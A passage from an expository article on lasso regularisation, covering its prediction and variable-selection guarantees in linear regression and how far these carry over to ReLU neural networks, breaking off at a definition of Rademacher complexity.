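# Lasso regularisation in neural networks, and how far its statistical guarantees carry over from linear models

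## Penalties, neural networks and what complexity means

Lasso regularisation fits a statistical model by minimising its error on the data plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In linear regression, this shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, so the fitted model uses only some of the available variables. Statisticians have proved results about when such a model predicts well and when it keeps the right variables. Engineers also train neural networks with this penalty, or a similar one that uses squares instead of absolute values, but the theory for linear models does not apply to these networks without modification.

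One example will serve throughout. A laboratory measures the activity of 1,000 genes in each of 300 patients and wants to predict how strongly a patient responds to a drug. Only 10 of the genes matter, and nobody knows which. In the usual notation, there are p = 1,000 inputs, n = 300 samples and s = 10 relevant inputs. Statisticians test their methods at about this scale. For example, the simulations in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) include a setting with p = 1,000, s = 10 and only 100 samples.

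### Linear regression and three penalties

Linear regression models the response as a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + noise

Least squares finds the coefficients β that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed responses. With 300 patients and 1,000 coefficients, a perfect fit means solving 300 equations in 1,000 unknowns. If the equations do not contradict each other, the solutions fill a space of at least 700 dimensions. Every solution reproduces the observed responses exactly, including the noise, and most predict badly for new patients, a problem called overfitting. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, described the set of perfect fits as a valley in the error surface and pointed out that the training examples contain no information for choosing a point in it.

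A penalty supplies a reason to choose. The fit now minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ P(β)

where xᵢ·β is the prediction for patient i and P is one of the following:

- L1, the lasso: P(β) = |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|
- L2, ridge regression or weight decay: P(β) = β₁² + β₂² + … + βₚ²
- Group lasso: P(β) = ‖β_A‖ + ‖β_B‖ + …, where A, B and so on are groups of coefficients that the analyst fixes in advance, and ‖β_A‖ is the length of group A, the square root of its sum of squares

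The penalty strength λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the fit. At λ = 0 the lasso reduces to least squares, and above some value of λ it sets every coefficient to zero. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data for a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest error on the rest.

A two-input example shows how L1 and L2 differ. Take one sample with inputs (2, 1) and response 2, so that any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits perfectly. The perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values (L1) is (1, 0), and the one with the smallest sum of squares (L2) is (0.8, 0.4). L1 uses only the first input, whose coefficient has the larger effect on the prediction, while L2 uses both. In a model with 1,000 genes of which 10 matter, L2 similarly gives nearly every irrelevant gene a small nonzero coefficient.

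The effect of λ is easiest to see when the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale. Suppose least squares gives coefficients of 3 and 0.4, and λ = 0.5. The lasso subtracts 0.5 from the size of each and stops at zero, which leaves 2.5 and 0. Ridge regression divides both by 1 + 2λ = 2, which leaves 1.5 and 0.2, so it shrinks a nonzero coefficient but never makes it exactly zero.

The group lasso applies the same subtraction to whole groups of coefficients. A group with coefficients (3, 4) has length 5. The penalty shortens that length, and if the length is small enough, it sets every coefficient in the group to zero. Otherwise, all the coefficients generally stay nonzero. In a network, a natural group is the set of all weights leaving one input.

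### A ReLU network

A feedforward neural network replaces the single weighted sum by several layers of them. Between the layers sits a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With input x and L hidden layers, the network computes

h⁽⁰⁾ = x

h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾) for l = 1, …, L

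f(x) = a·h⁽ᴸ⁾ + c

Each entry of h⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of one hidden neuron. The matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights into layer l and the vector b⁽ˡ⁾ its biases, which shift the point at which each neuron switches on. The vector a and the number c form the output. Here is a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂)

f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 1

At x = (1, 1), both neurons output 2, so f = 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. At x = (2, 0), the first neuron outputs 5, while the second receives −2 and outputs 0, so f = 15 − 0 + 1 = 16. Even this small network has nine parameters. A network for the 1,000 genes with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons has 50,000 weights in its first layer and 50,101 parameters in total.

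Training minimises the same objective as before, with f(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ·β and the weights in place of β. The penalty usually excludes the biases. Training starts from random weights, computes the slope of the objective with respect to each weight, moves every weight a small step downhill, and repeats these last two steps many thousands of times. The lasso objective in linear regression is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. A network's objective is not convex, so training can stop at weights that are not the global minimiser, and two runs from different starting points usually end at different weights.

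The L2 penalty is called "weight decay" because it shrinks the weights during training. Krogh and Hertz wrote the penalty as half of λ times the sum of squares, which adds a term −λw to the update of each weight w. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the penalty shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step, though the gradient of the error on the data can offset this.

### Early history

Researchers penalised the squares of a network's weights before they penalised the absolute values. Krogh and Hertz credited a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton with the observation that the penalty on squares, known as weight decay, improves predictions, and set out to explain why. They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English text. Their network had about 8,400 weights and learned from between 400 and 5,000 words. A very weak penalty (λ = 0.00008) clearly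 lowered the squared error on 1,000 other words. The share of wrong phonemes also fell, but by less.

Peter Williams at the University of Sussex brought the L1 penalty to neural networks. Williams (1993), *Improved generalization and network pruning using adaptive Laplace regularization*, was presented at a conference in May 1993, eight months before a statistics journal received the manuscript that gave the lasso its name. Williams (1994), *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, published in Neural Computation in 1995, gave the full argument. In Bayesian terms, a penalty expresses a prior, which is a belief about the weights before any data arrive. The L2 penalty corresponds to a bell curve, and the L1 penalty to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Williams observed that networks of the time used S-shaped functions such as the hyperbolic tangent,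 so one can flip the sign of a weight and compensate elsewhere without changing the network's function. The prior should therefore depend only on a weight's absolute value, and a standard maximum-entropy argument then gives the Laplace distribution. Williams noted that this reasoning does not apply to linear regression in general. It does not apply to ReLU networks either, because the ReLU lacks the symmetry that the sign flip needs.

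His account of why the L1 penalty produces zeros does not depend on that argument. At a minimum of the penalised error, the slope of the unpenalised error with respect to each nonzero weight must have size exactly λ. If the size of that slope is below λ when a weight is zero, the weight stays at zero and one can delete its connection. The pull of an L2 penalty fades as a weight approaches zero, so the weight ends at exactly zero only if the slope of the unpenalised error is also zero there.

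Williams tested the method on a simulated robot arm with 200 noisy examples and networks of 5 to 20 hidden neurons. Performance changed little beyond around 13 neurons, because the penalty pruned the extra connections in larger networks.

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the name "lasso", short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", for linear models. Tibshirani stated the method as a limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is equivalent to a penalty with a matching λ.

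### Three goals that pull apart

Tibshirani proposed the lasso to improve prediction and to produce models that people can interpret. Neural network engineers also want smaller networks, which need less memory and computation. A penalty that serves one of these goals may do little for another.

Tibshirani's simulations show that the lasso can predict well without picking exactly the right variables. In one, 3 of 8 variables mattered and each data set had 20 observations. The lasso had a median squared error of 1.93, against 2.79 for least squares and 2.44 for best-subset selection, which searches over all combinations of variables. Yet the lasso picked exactly the right three variables only 2.5% of the time, mostly because it kept extra ones. Its selection included all three 95.5% of the time. Best-subset selection was exactly right 24% of the time but kept all three true variables only 53.5%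 of the time. The lasso's advantage depends on few variables mattering. When Tibshirani gave all eight the same modest coefficient, ridge regression had an error of 2.30, against the lasso's 4.87.

A network can lose most of its weights and still need every input. If an L1 penalty removes 49 of the 50 weights leaving each gene in the 50-neuron network for the gene data, the first layer loses 98% of its weights, but the network still needs all 1,000 measurements. A gene can be dropped only when all 50 of its weights are zero, which is why they are grouped. A smaller network also doesn't necessarily predict better. *Pruning from Adaptive Regularization*, by Hansen and Rasmussen, uses the simplest possible model, estimating the mean of one random variable, to show that pruning by an adaptive penalty can raise the error on new data when the penalty's assumptions fit the problem poorly.

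### Size and effective capacity

The number of parameters is often a poor measure of a model's complexity. A limit on the sum of absolute coefficients leaves the gene regression with 1,000 coefficients, but fewer linear functions satisfy the limit as it tightens. For networks, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, distinguished representational capacity, the set of functions that a model can express with some setting of its parameters, from effective capacity, the set that the model and its training procedure together can reach, given some data set. Since a penalty is part of the training procedure, it can reduce effective capacity without changing the parameter count. Reed and Marks (1999) gave the intuition in *Neural Smithing*: large weights tend to produce sharp jumps in the output for small changes in the input, so small weights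 favour smoother functions.

One way to gauge a network's effective capacity is to measure how well it learns randomly assigned labels, which it can do only by memorising them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard networks can learn such labels perfectly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that image classifiers' accuracy on random labels rose with network width until it reached 100%. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), weight decay lowered accuracy on random labels. The 2024 measurement is indirect, however, because only one added layer learned the random labels. It shows how much the rest of the network had retained about individual examples, which is a proxy for the functions it could have fitted.

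Effective capacity does not determine how well a network will predict, either. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise, and argued that a capacity measure that does not depend on the data is unlikely to explain the networks' performance.

### Reordering and rescaling

Two operations change a ReLU network's weights without changing the function it computes. The first reorders the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights. The second multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). The table shows both operations on the two-neuron network above, with the output bias fixed at 1.

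| Version | Neuron 1: weights in; bias; weight out | Neuron 2: weights in; bias; weight out | f(1, 1) | f(2, 0) | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1; 1; 3 | −1, 3; 0; −2 | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| Reordered | −1, 3; 0; −2 | 2, −1; 1; 3 | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled by 10 | 20, −10; 10; 0.3 | −1, 3; 0; −2 | 3 | 16 | 36.3 |

Rescaling triples the L1 penalty and also changes the L2 penalty, without changing any predictions. Linear regression has a mild version of this problem, since recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100. Analysts deal with this by standardising the inputs first, as Tibshirani did, but a hidden neuron has no natural unit to standardise to.

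These symmetries make only a small correction to the parameter count. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, counted the functions needed to approximate, to within a distance ε, every function that a given network with bounded weights can compute. The simple bound grows like (1/ε)ˢ, where S is the number of parameters. Accounting for rescaling lowers the exponent by one for each hidden neuron, and accounting for reordering divides the bound by the number of possible orders. For the 50-neuron gene network, the exponent falls from 50,101 to 50,051, or about 0.1 per cent. The 50 neurons can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, but dividing by that number does not change the exponent.

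The same symmetries matter a great deal for a theorem about coefficients. A linear function has only one set of coefficients. For example, β₇ is the change in the output when x₇ rises by one unit. If data from 300 patients don't determine β₇, data from enough patients with sufficiently varied genes would. But more data can't determine a network's weights uniquely, because even complete knowledge of the function doesn't determine the order and scale of its neurons.

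Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They also constructed networks whose weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed. A survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, gives the simpler example of a neuron with incoming weight 0, which outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, although no rescaling turns one bias into the other.

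The lasso's theorems about prediction error and its theorems about coefficients therefore need separate treatment. Those about prediction error concern the fitted function, so one can at least ask whether they hold for a network. Those about coefficients apply only when the data determine the coefficients, and "the estimate of β₇ lies close to its true value" has no counterpart when the true function has no particular seventh weight. Zero weights are more informative than the values of other weights, because if all the weights leaving a gene are zero in one version of a network, they are zero in every reordered and rescaled version. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a penalised network has found the 10 relevant genes. Non-zero weights are weaker evidence that a gene matters, because the gene may feed only two identical neurons whose opposite output weights cancel, in which case it has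 no effect on the prediction.

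## What the lasso guarantees in a linear model

Theorems about the lasso's predictions need weaker conditions than theorems about which variables it keeps. Both usually assume that the responses follow y = Xβ* + ε, where X has one row per patient and one column per gene, β* holds the true coefficients, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. The support S is the set of genes with nonzero true coefficients. Below, each column of X has a mean square of 1, ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and log is the natural logarithm.

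### Soft thresholding

The lasso has an exact formula when the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages to zero over the sample. The squared error then splits into one term per coefficient. Apart from a constant, the objective is the sum over all inputs j of

½(zⱼ − βⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|

where zⱼ is the least-squares coefficient. Each term involves only one coefficient, so one can minimise the terms separately. For positive β the slope is β − z + λ, which equals zero at β = z − λ. This point is positive only if z exceeds λ. In the same way, a z below −λ gives β = z + λ. If z lies between −λ and λ, the objective rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at zero. In one line:

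β̂ = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0)

This rule, called soft thresholding, turned coefficients of 3 and 0.4 into 2.5 and 0 in the earlier example with λ = 0.5. Ridge shrinks each coefficient by a fixed proportion, while the lasso subtracts a fixed amount, however large the coefficient is. This shrinkage bias causes several of the lasso's failures to find the right variables.

Soft thresholding still comes close to the accuracy of an oracle that knows which true means are larger than the noise. Suppose we observe 1,000 unknown means once each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The oracle would keep the observations of the larger means and replace the rest with zero. Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, recounts a 1994 result of Donoho and Johnstone that the expected squared error of soft thresholding is at most about 2 log n times the oracle's, or 14 times for 1,000 means.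 No method has a better factor in the worst case.

### Convexity

When the inputs are correlated, there is no such formula, so software has to search for the minimum. The search is reliable because the objective is convex, and Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov point out in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (2008) that standard convex optimisation is enough. A theorem about the global minimiser therefore applies to the estimate an analyst gets.

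The minimiser need not be unique. If two genes have identical measurements, the lasso can divide a coefficient between them in any proportion. But all minimisers give the same fitted values. If two of them had different fitted values, their average would have a lower objective than either, because the squared error is strictly convex in the fitted values.

One can also check a solution directly, using the conditions with which Williams explained zeros in networks. In a linear model, the average product of input j with the residuals y − Xβ̂ must equal λ times the sign of β̂ⱼ if that coefficient is non-zero, and must have absolute value at most λ if it is zero. Because the objective is convex, any β̂ that meets these conditions is a global minimiser.

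### Prediction error without conditions on the inputs

The simplest guarantee, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra, bounds the average squared difference between the predicted and noise-free responses of the patients in the sample. This average is ‖XΔ‖²/n, where Δ = β̂ − β* is the error in the coefficients.

The lasso estimate minimises the objective, so its objective is no higher than that of the true coefficients:

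(1/2n)‖y − Xβ̂‖² + λ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ (1/2n)‖ε‖² + λ‖β*‖₁

Substituting y − Xβ̂ = ε − XΔ, expanding the square and cancelling ‖ε‖² gives

(1/2n)‖XΔ‖² ≤ (1/n) ε·XΔ + λ‖β*‖₁ − λ‖β̂‖₁

The term with ε measures how far the lasso can profit from fitting noise. Let λ₀ be the largest absolute value of xⱼ·ε/n over all genes j, where xⱼ is the column of measurements for gene j. This is the effective noise: the closest match between the noise and any single input. The noise term is then at most λ₀‖Δ‖₁, which is at most λ₀(‖β̂‖₁ + ‖β*‖₁). If λ is at least λ₀, the terms in β̂ cancel or help, leaving

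(1/n)‖XΔ‖² ≤ 4λ‖β*‖₁

The required size of λ depends on the largest of the p noise terms xⱼ·ε/n. For Gaussian noise, each term has standard deviation σ/√n, and the largest stays below 2σ√(log(p)/n) with probability at least 1 − 1/p, or 99.9% for 1,000 genes. With λ at that level, the prediction error is at most 8σ‖β*‖₁√(log(p)/n), which is called the slow rate. Quadrupling the number of patients halves this bound, while going from a thousand genes to a million raises it by only 41%.

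The argument allows any correlations between genes. It also does not require most coefficients to be zero, since 1,000 tiny coefficients can have a small sum. It uses minimisation only in the first line, so the bound holds for any β̂ whose objective is no higher than that of β*.

If all one knows about β* is that ‖β*‖₁ ≤ R, no method can improve on the slow rate by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited computing time. This holds when the inputs are not too redundant and their number is large compared with R√n. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, proved that the minimax prediction error over all coefficient vectors in the L1 ball ‖β*‖₁ ≤ R is proportional to Rσ√(log(p)/n), up to constants that depend on the inputs. The minimax error is the worst-case error of the best possible method.

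### The fast rate under sparsity

A better rate is possible if only s coefficients are non-zero. Set λ to at least twice the effective noise, and split Δ into the errors on the relevant genes, Δ_S, and the errors on all the others, Δ_rest. The same algebra then gives

(1/n)‖XΔ‖² ≤ 3λ‖Δ_S‖₁ − λ‖Δ_rest‖₁

The left side cannot be negative, so the errors on the irrelevant genes add up to at most three times the errors on the relevant ones. This rules out most of the ways in which the coefficients could be wrong. With more genes than patients, some changes to the coefficients leave every prediction in the sample unchanged, and the data cannot reveal an error in one of those directions. Bickel and colleagues therefore required only that no such direction satisfies the factor-of-three limit. Their restricted eigenvalue condition is that

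κ = min ‖Xδ‖ / (√n ‖δ_S‖) > 0

where the minimum runs over every set S of at most s genes and every non-zero δ with ‖δ_rest‖₁ ≤ 3‖δ_S‖₁. Since ‖Δ_S‖₁ is at most √s times the length of Δ_S, the two inequalities combine into

(1/n)‖XΔ‖² ≤ 9λ²s/κ²

With λ proportional to σ√(log(p)/n), the error falls like s·log(p)/n, which is the fast rate. The theorem of Bickel and colleagues has this form with a constant of 16 in place of 9. Under the same condition, they also proved that the absolute errors in the coefficients sum to at most a constant times σs√(log(p)/n). Least squares on the 10 relevant genes alone would have an expected prediction error of σ²s/n. The lasso bound has an extra factor of log(p) because the relevant genes are not known in advance, and a factor of 1/κ² because genes can be correlated.

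The table applies both bounds to the gene example, with 10 true coefficients equal to 1 and σ = 1. Each bound holds with probability at least 99.9%, and κ is 1, its largest possible value.

| Patients | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12.1 | 33.2 |
| 3,000 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 30,000 | 1.2 | 0.33 |

These bounds are loose. If the genes are uncorrelated, predicting the average response for everyone gives an error of about 10, so neither bound is informative for 300 patients. With 3,000 patients, ordinary least squares has an expected error of 0.33, a tenth of the better bound. The theorems are useful for showing how the error scales. Tenfold more data divides the slow-rate bound by about 3.2 and the fast-rate bound by 10, and both bounds depend on the number of irrelevant inputs only through its logarithm.

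The fast rate doesn't require the true function to be linear. Bickel and colleagues also proved an oracle inequality for arbitrary functions. It bounds the lasso's error by a factor slightly above 1 times the smallest achievable sum of the error of a linear model with at most s inputs and a complexity term proportional to s·log(p)/n. The lasso therefore does nearly as well as the best sparse linear approximation, even though it must find it from noisy data.

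The restricted eigenvalue condition fails in some simple cases. If a relevant gene has an exact duplicate, raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction, so κ = 0, though the slow rate still applies. Bickel and colleagues gave a similar example with step functions as inputs. A sum of a few steps is a natural sparse model, but two steps at almost the same place are nearly identical. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (2009) compared the conditions in the literature and found that a slightly weaker one, the compatibility condition, also suffices. Both conditions hold for more data sets than older ones that directly limited the correlations between inputs.

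The restriction comes partly from the lasso's computational shortcut. Raskutti and colleagues showed that least squares over all models with at most s inputs attains the fast rate for prediction with any X. Searching those models one by one is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 genes from 1,000.

### When the lasso finds the right variables

The lasso can predict well and still select the wrong variables, as it did in Tibshirani's simulations. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, gave an example with three inputs. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, are independent and determine the response. The third is irrelevant but overlaps with both:

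x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise. With true coefficients of 2 and 3 for the relevant inputs and 1,000 observations, the lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it as λ fell.

The optimality conditions explain why. Suppose that the solution used only x₁ and x₂, with positive coefficients. The average product of each with the residuals would then be exactly λ. For x₃ it would be ⅔λ + ⅔λ = 4λ/3, apart from a small contribution from e. This exceeds λ, so x₃ could not have a zero coefficient. One unit of x₃ replaces two-thirds of a unit of each relevant input, which adds 1 to the sum of absolute coefficients instead of 4/3. More data does not help, because the correlations between the inputs stay the same. When Zhao and Yu changed the first coefficient from 2 to −2, the two contributions cancelled and the lasso found the right inputs.

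Their irrepresentable condition generalises this calculation. Each irrelevant input is regressed on all the relevant ones, and each resulting coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient. The sum of these products must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant input. For a fixed number of inputs, Zhao and Yu proved that this condition is sufficient for selection consistency and, apart from borderline cases, necessary. If it fails, no choice of λ recovers the support and signs with probability tending to one. If it holds with a fixed margin and the noise is Gaussian, selection remains consistent even when the number of inputs grows exponentially with a power of the sample size, provided the relevant coefficients are large enough.

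In the three-input example, the lasso predicts at the fast rate because the restricted eigenvalue condition holds, which means the data can reveal an error in the coefficients. It keeps selecting an irrelevant input because that input can substitute for relevant ones at a lower penalty, which violates the irrepresentable condition.

Zhao and Yu tested how often random correlation matrices satisfy the irrepresentable condition. They drew matrices like those produced by independent inputs with only as many observations as inputs. When an eighth of the inputs were relevant, the condition held for all the matrices with 8 inputs but only 19.5% of those with 256. When half were relevant, it held for 33.8% of the matrices with 8 inputs and 1.3% of those with 32. In another simulation, they generated 100 sets of inputs, with 5 of the 32 inputs relevant, and 1,000 response vectors for each set. The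 lasso almost always had a correct solution at some λ when the condition held by a margin of more than 0.2, and almost never when it failed by more than 0.3.

A simple sufficient condition is that all correlations stay clearly below 1/(2s − 1) in size. With s = 10 relevant genes, the limit is 0.053. Even two unrelated genes typically have a sample correlation of about 0.06 across 300 patients, so real data would almost never meet this condition. A sharper analysis exists for random inputs.

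### How many samples support recovery needs

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found how much data the lasso needs when the inputs are independent Gaussian variables. As the problem grows, the probability of recovering the support and signs tends to one if n exceeds

2s·log(p − s) + s + 1

by any fixed percentage in its leading term, given a suitable λ and large enough coefficients. If n falls short by a fixed percentage, the probability tends to zero for every λ. With p = 1,000 and s = 10, the threshold is about 149 samples, so the laboratory's 300 patients are about twice as many as it needs. The same 300 patients would be just enough for 20 relevant genes. For correlated Gaussian inputs that satisfy a version of the irrepresentable condition, Wainwright proved separate upper and lower thresholds with the same dependence on s and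 p.

Wainwright also ran simulations with 128, 256 and 512 inputs. The share of 200 trials that achieved perfect recovery rose steeply near the predicted sample size, and more steeply when there were more inputs.

The theorem also requires a minimum signal size. The penalty λ must be much larger than √(log(p − s)/n) to exclude every irrelevant input. The smallest relevant coefficient must be much larger than λ + √(log(s)/n), so that shrinkage and noise do not set its estimate to zero. Wainwright suggested λ = √(log(s)·log(p − s)/n), which is 0.23 for the gene data with σ = 1. A gene with a true coefficient of 0.1 would probably be dropped from the model, even with far more than 149 patients. Part of this limit applies to every method. *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (Sardy, van Cutsem and van de Geer, 2026) describes the known detection boundary for n means observed once each. No procedure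 can detect signals below σ√(2r·log n), where r is between 0 and 1 and depends on how sparse the signals are.

The required sample size, by contrast, is partly a limitation of the lasso. According to *Price of Quality* (Chaabouni and Gamarnik, 2026), no method can recover the support with fewer than about 2s·log(p/s)/log(s) samples, which is 40 in the gene example. Between that number and Wainwright's threshold, a search over all possible supports succeeds, at least when the non-zero coefficients all equal 1. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same, because good solutions in this range form clusters with wide gaps between them, and efficient algorithms often fail on problems with this structure. Chaabouni and Gamarnik also proved that the lasso's threshold stays the same if some measurements are noisier than others. Only the average noise level matters, and it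 affects the choice of λ but not the required number of samples.

Experiments with exact algorithms make the computational barrier look less firm. Bertsimas and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression*, developed a method that finds the best ridge-penalised model with a given number of inputs, using a small penalty. With enough samples, it solved problems with n and p in the hundreds of thousands within seconds and recovered the full support, but with too few, its running time grew in proportion to the number of possible supports. The change occurred below the lasso's sample-size threshold, so in those simulations an exact method was fast and accurate where the lasso still failed. Simulations at particular sizes cannot refute a conjecture about the limit of ever larger problems, but they show that the lasso's threshold is not a practical limit for every method.

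### False discoveries when many variables matter

Wainwright's threshold grows with s, so perfect recovery becomes unrealistic when a sizeable fraction of the inputs matters. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that, in this setting, the lasso starts selecting irrelevant inputs early on the path, while the penalty is still strict. The lasso path is the series of solutions as λ falls towards zero from a value that excludes every input.

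They simulated 1,000 independent inputs and 1,010 observations, with 200 true coefficients of 4 and noise of standard deviation 1. These signals are so strong that the 200 largest least-squares coefficients almost certainly belong to the 200 relevant inputs. But on the lasso path, the first irrelevant input entered after an average of only 32 relevant ones, and between 22 and 54 irrelevant inputs entered before the last relevant one.

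Shrinkage causes these errors. It makes each selected coefficient too small, so the residuals still contain part of that input's effect. With many relevant inputs, these remaining effects add up to what Su and colleagues call shrinkage noise, and some irrelevant inputs happen to correlate with it strongly enough to be selected. Zhao and Yu similarly explained that when inputs are correlated, the lasso uses irrelevant ones to make up for over-shrinking the relevant ones.

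Su and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the inputs are independent Gaussian variables and the number of relevant inputs is a fixed fraction of p, as n and p grow in proportion. They calculated the lowest share of false discoveries the lasso can achieve for each share of relevant inputs found. No λ gives a lower share, even if it is chosen after seeing the data and there is no noise. With 300 samples for every 1,000 inputs, 150 of them relevant, the lasso cannot find more than about 68% of the relevant inputs, however strong their effects. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients, which causes no shrinkage, can separate relevant from irrelevant inputs perfectly in the limit of strong signals, as long as there are fewer relevant inputs than samples.

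This result is consistent with Wainwright's, because in the cases where his analysis shows the lasso succeeding, the fraction of relevant inputs shrinks to zero. In simulations with 1,000 observations and 1,000 inputs, Su and colleagues found that a few strong signals all entered before any irrelevant input. False selections became a serious problem at about n/(2·log p) relevant inputs, or 72 in their simulation. The same formula gives about 22 for the gene data, so 10 relevant genes are within the safe range. Errors can still occur just below the threshold, though. With 250 observations, 1,000 inputs and 18 strong signals, an average of 13.4% of the selected inputs were false by the time all 18 had entered. By Wainwright's formula, that case needs about 267 observations.

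### Tuning for prediction or for selection

Cross-validation chooses λ to minimise prediction error, but the best λ for prediction is generally too small for selecting the right inputs. An example with soft thresholding shows how large this conflict is. There are 100 orthonormal inputs, 10 of which have very large coefficients, and errors are measured in units of σ/√n, the standard error of a least-squares coefficient. Least squares has an expected total squared error of 100, one for each coefficient.

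The lasso's expected error is lowest at λ = 1.14, where it is 33. At that λ, the model keeps 23 of the 90 irrelevant inputs on average, because an irrelevant coefficient exceeds 1.14 standard errors about a quarter of the time. Raising λ to 3.3 reduces that average to 0.09. But each of the 10 large coefficients is then 3.3 too small, and the error rises to 119, worse than least squares. More data does not remove this conflict between predicting well and excluding irrelevant inputs, because the standard error and the best λ for prediction shrink together.

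Zou proved the general version for a fixed number of inputs. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the lasso estimates the coefficients at the best possible rate, but the probability of selecting the right set of inputs stays below some constant less than one. If λ shrinks more slowly, selection can become consistent when the irrepresentable condition holds, but the coefficient estimates converge more slowly. Sardy and colleagues also note that cross-validation often fails to select the right set, so they instead choose λ from its behaviour on pure noise.

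### The adaptive lasso

Zou's repair is to penalise large coefficients less. The adaptive lasso starts from a first estimate β̃, such as least squares, and replaces the penalty by

λ Σⱼ |βⱼ| / |β̃ⱼ|^γ

for some positive γ. An input with a small first estimate gets a heavy penalty, and one with a large first estimate gets a light one. For orthonormal inputs and γ = 1, soft thresholding becomes

β̂ = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ/|z|, 0)

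In the example with 100 inputs, λ = 10.9 sets every coefficient below 3.3 standard errors to zero, as the strict lasso did. But a coefficient of 20 standard errors shrinks by only about 0.5 instead of 3.3. If all 10 relevant coefficients are that size, the total error is about 14, compared with 119 for the lasso at the same cut-off and 33 at its best λ.

The weights also solve the problem with three inputs. As the sample grows, the least-squares coefficient of x₃ tends to zero, so its penalty grows relative to those of x₁ and x₂ until using x₃ in their place no longer lowers the total penalty. Zou proved that, for a fixed number of inputs and a suitable λ, the adaptive lasso selects the right set with probability tending to one, without the irrepresentable condition. Its non-zero estimates have the same limiting distribution as least squares on the relevant inputs alone. With the weights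 fixed, the objective is still convex. To fit the model, an analyst can divide each input by its weight, run the ordinary lasso and divide the coefficients by the same weights.

With 1,000 genes and 300 patients, least squares has no unique solution, so the first estimate must come from another method, such as the lasso itself. The guarantee then depends on how good that estimate is. Zou's theorem also assumes that the true coefficients stay fixed as the sample grows, so every relevant coefficient eventually lies far above the cut-off. In a real sample, some may lie close to it and be selected in one data set but not in the next. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* warns that such large-sample results can give a wrong picture of how an estimator behaves, especially when it also selects the model. A confidence interval that treats the selected genes as if they had been known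 in advance can therefore be misleading.

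## How limits on the weights limit what a network can fit

The proof of the lasso's slow rate needs only a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients and a measure of how closely any input can match the noise. A similar argument for neural networks uses the size of the weights, instead of their number, to bound the gap between a network's error on the training data and its error on new data. The bound covers every network whose weights satisfy the limit, so it applies even when training does not reach the global minimiser.

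### Matching random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. For each of n training inputs, toss a fair coin to get a sign εᵢ of +1 or −1. Then pick the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs. The complexity of the class F is the average of this best agreement over all coin tosses:

R(F) = E max (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ)

where the maximum runs over all functions f in F. A class with only one function has complexity zero, because a fixed set of outputs agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees.

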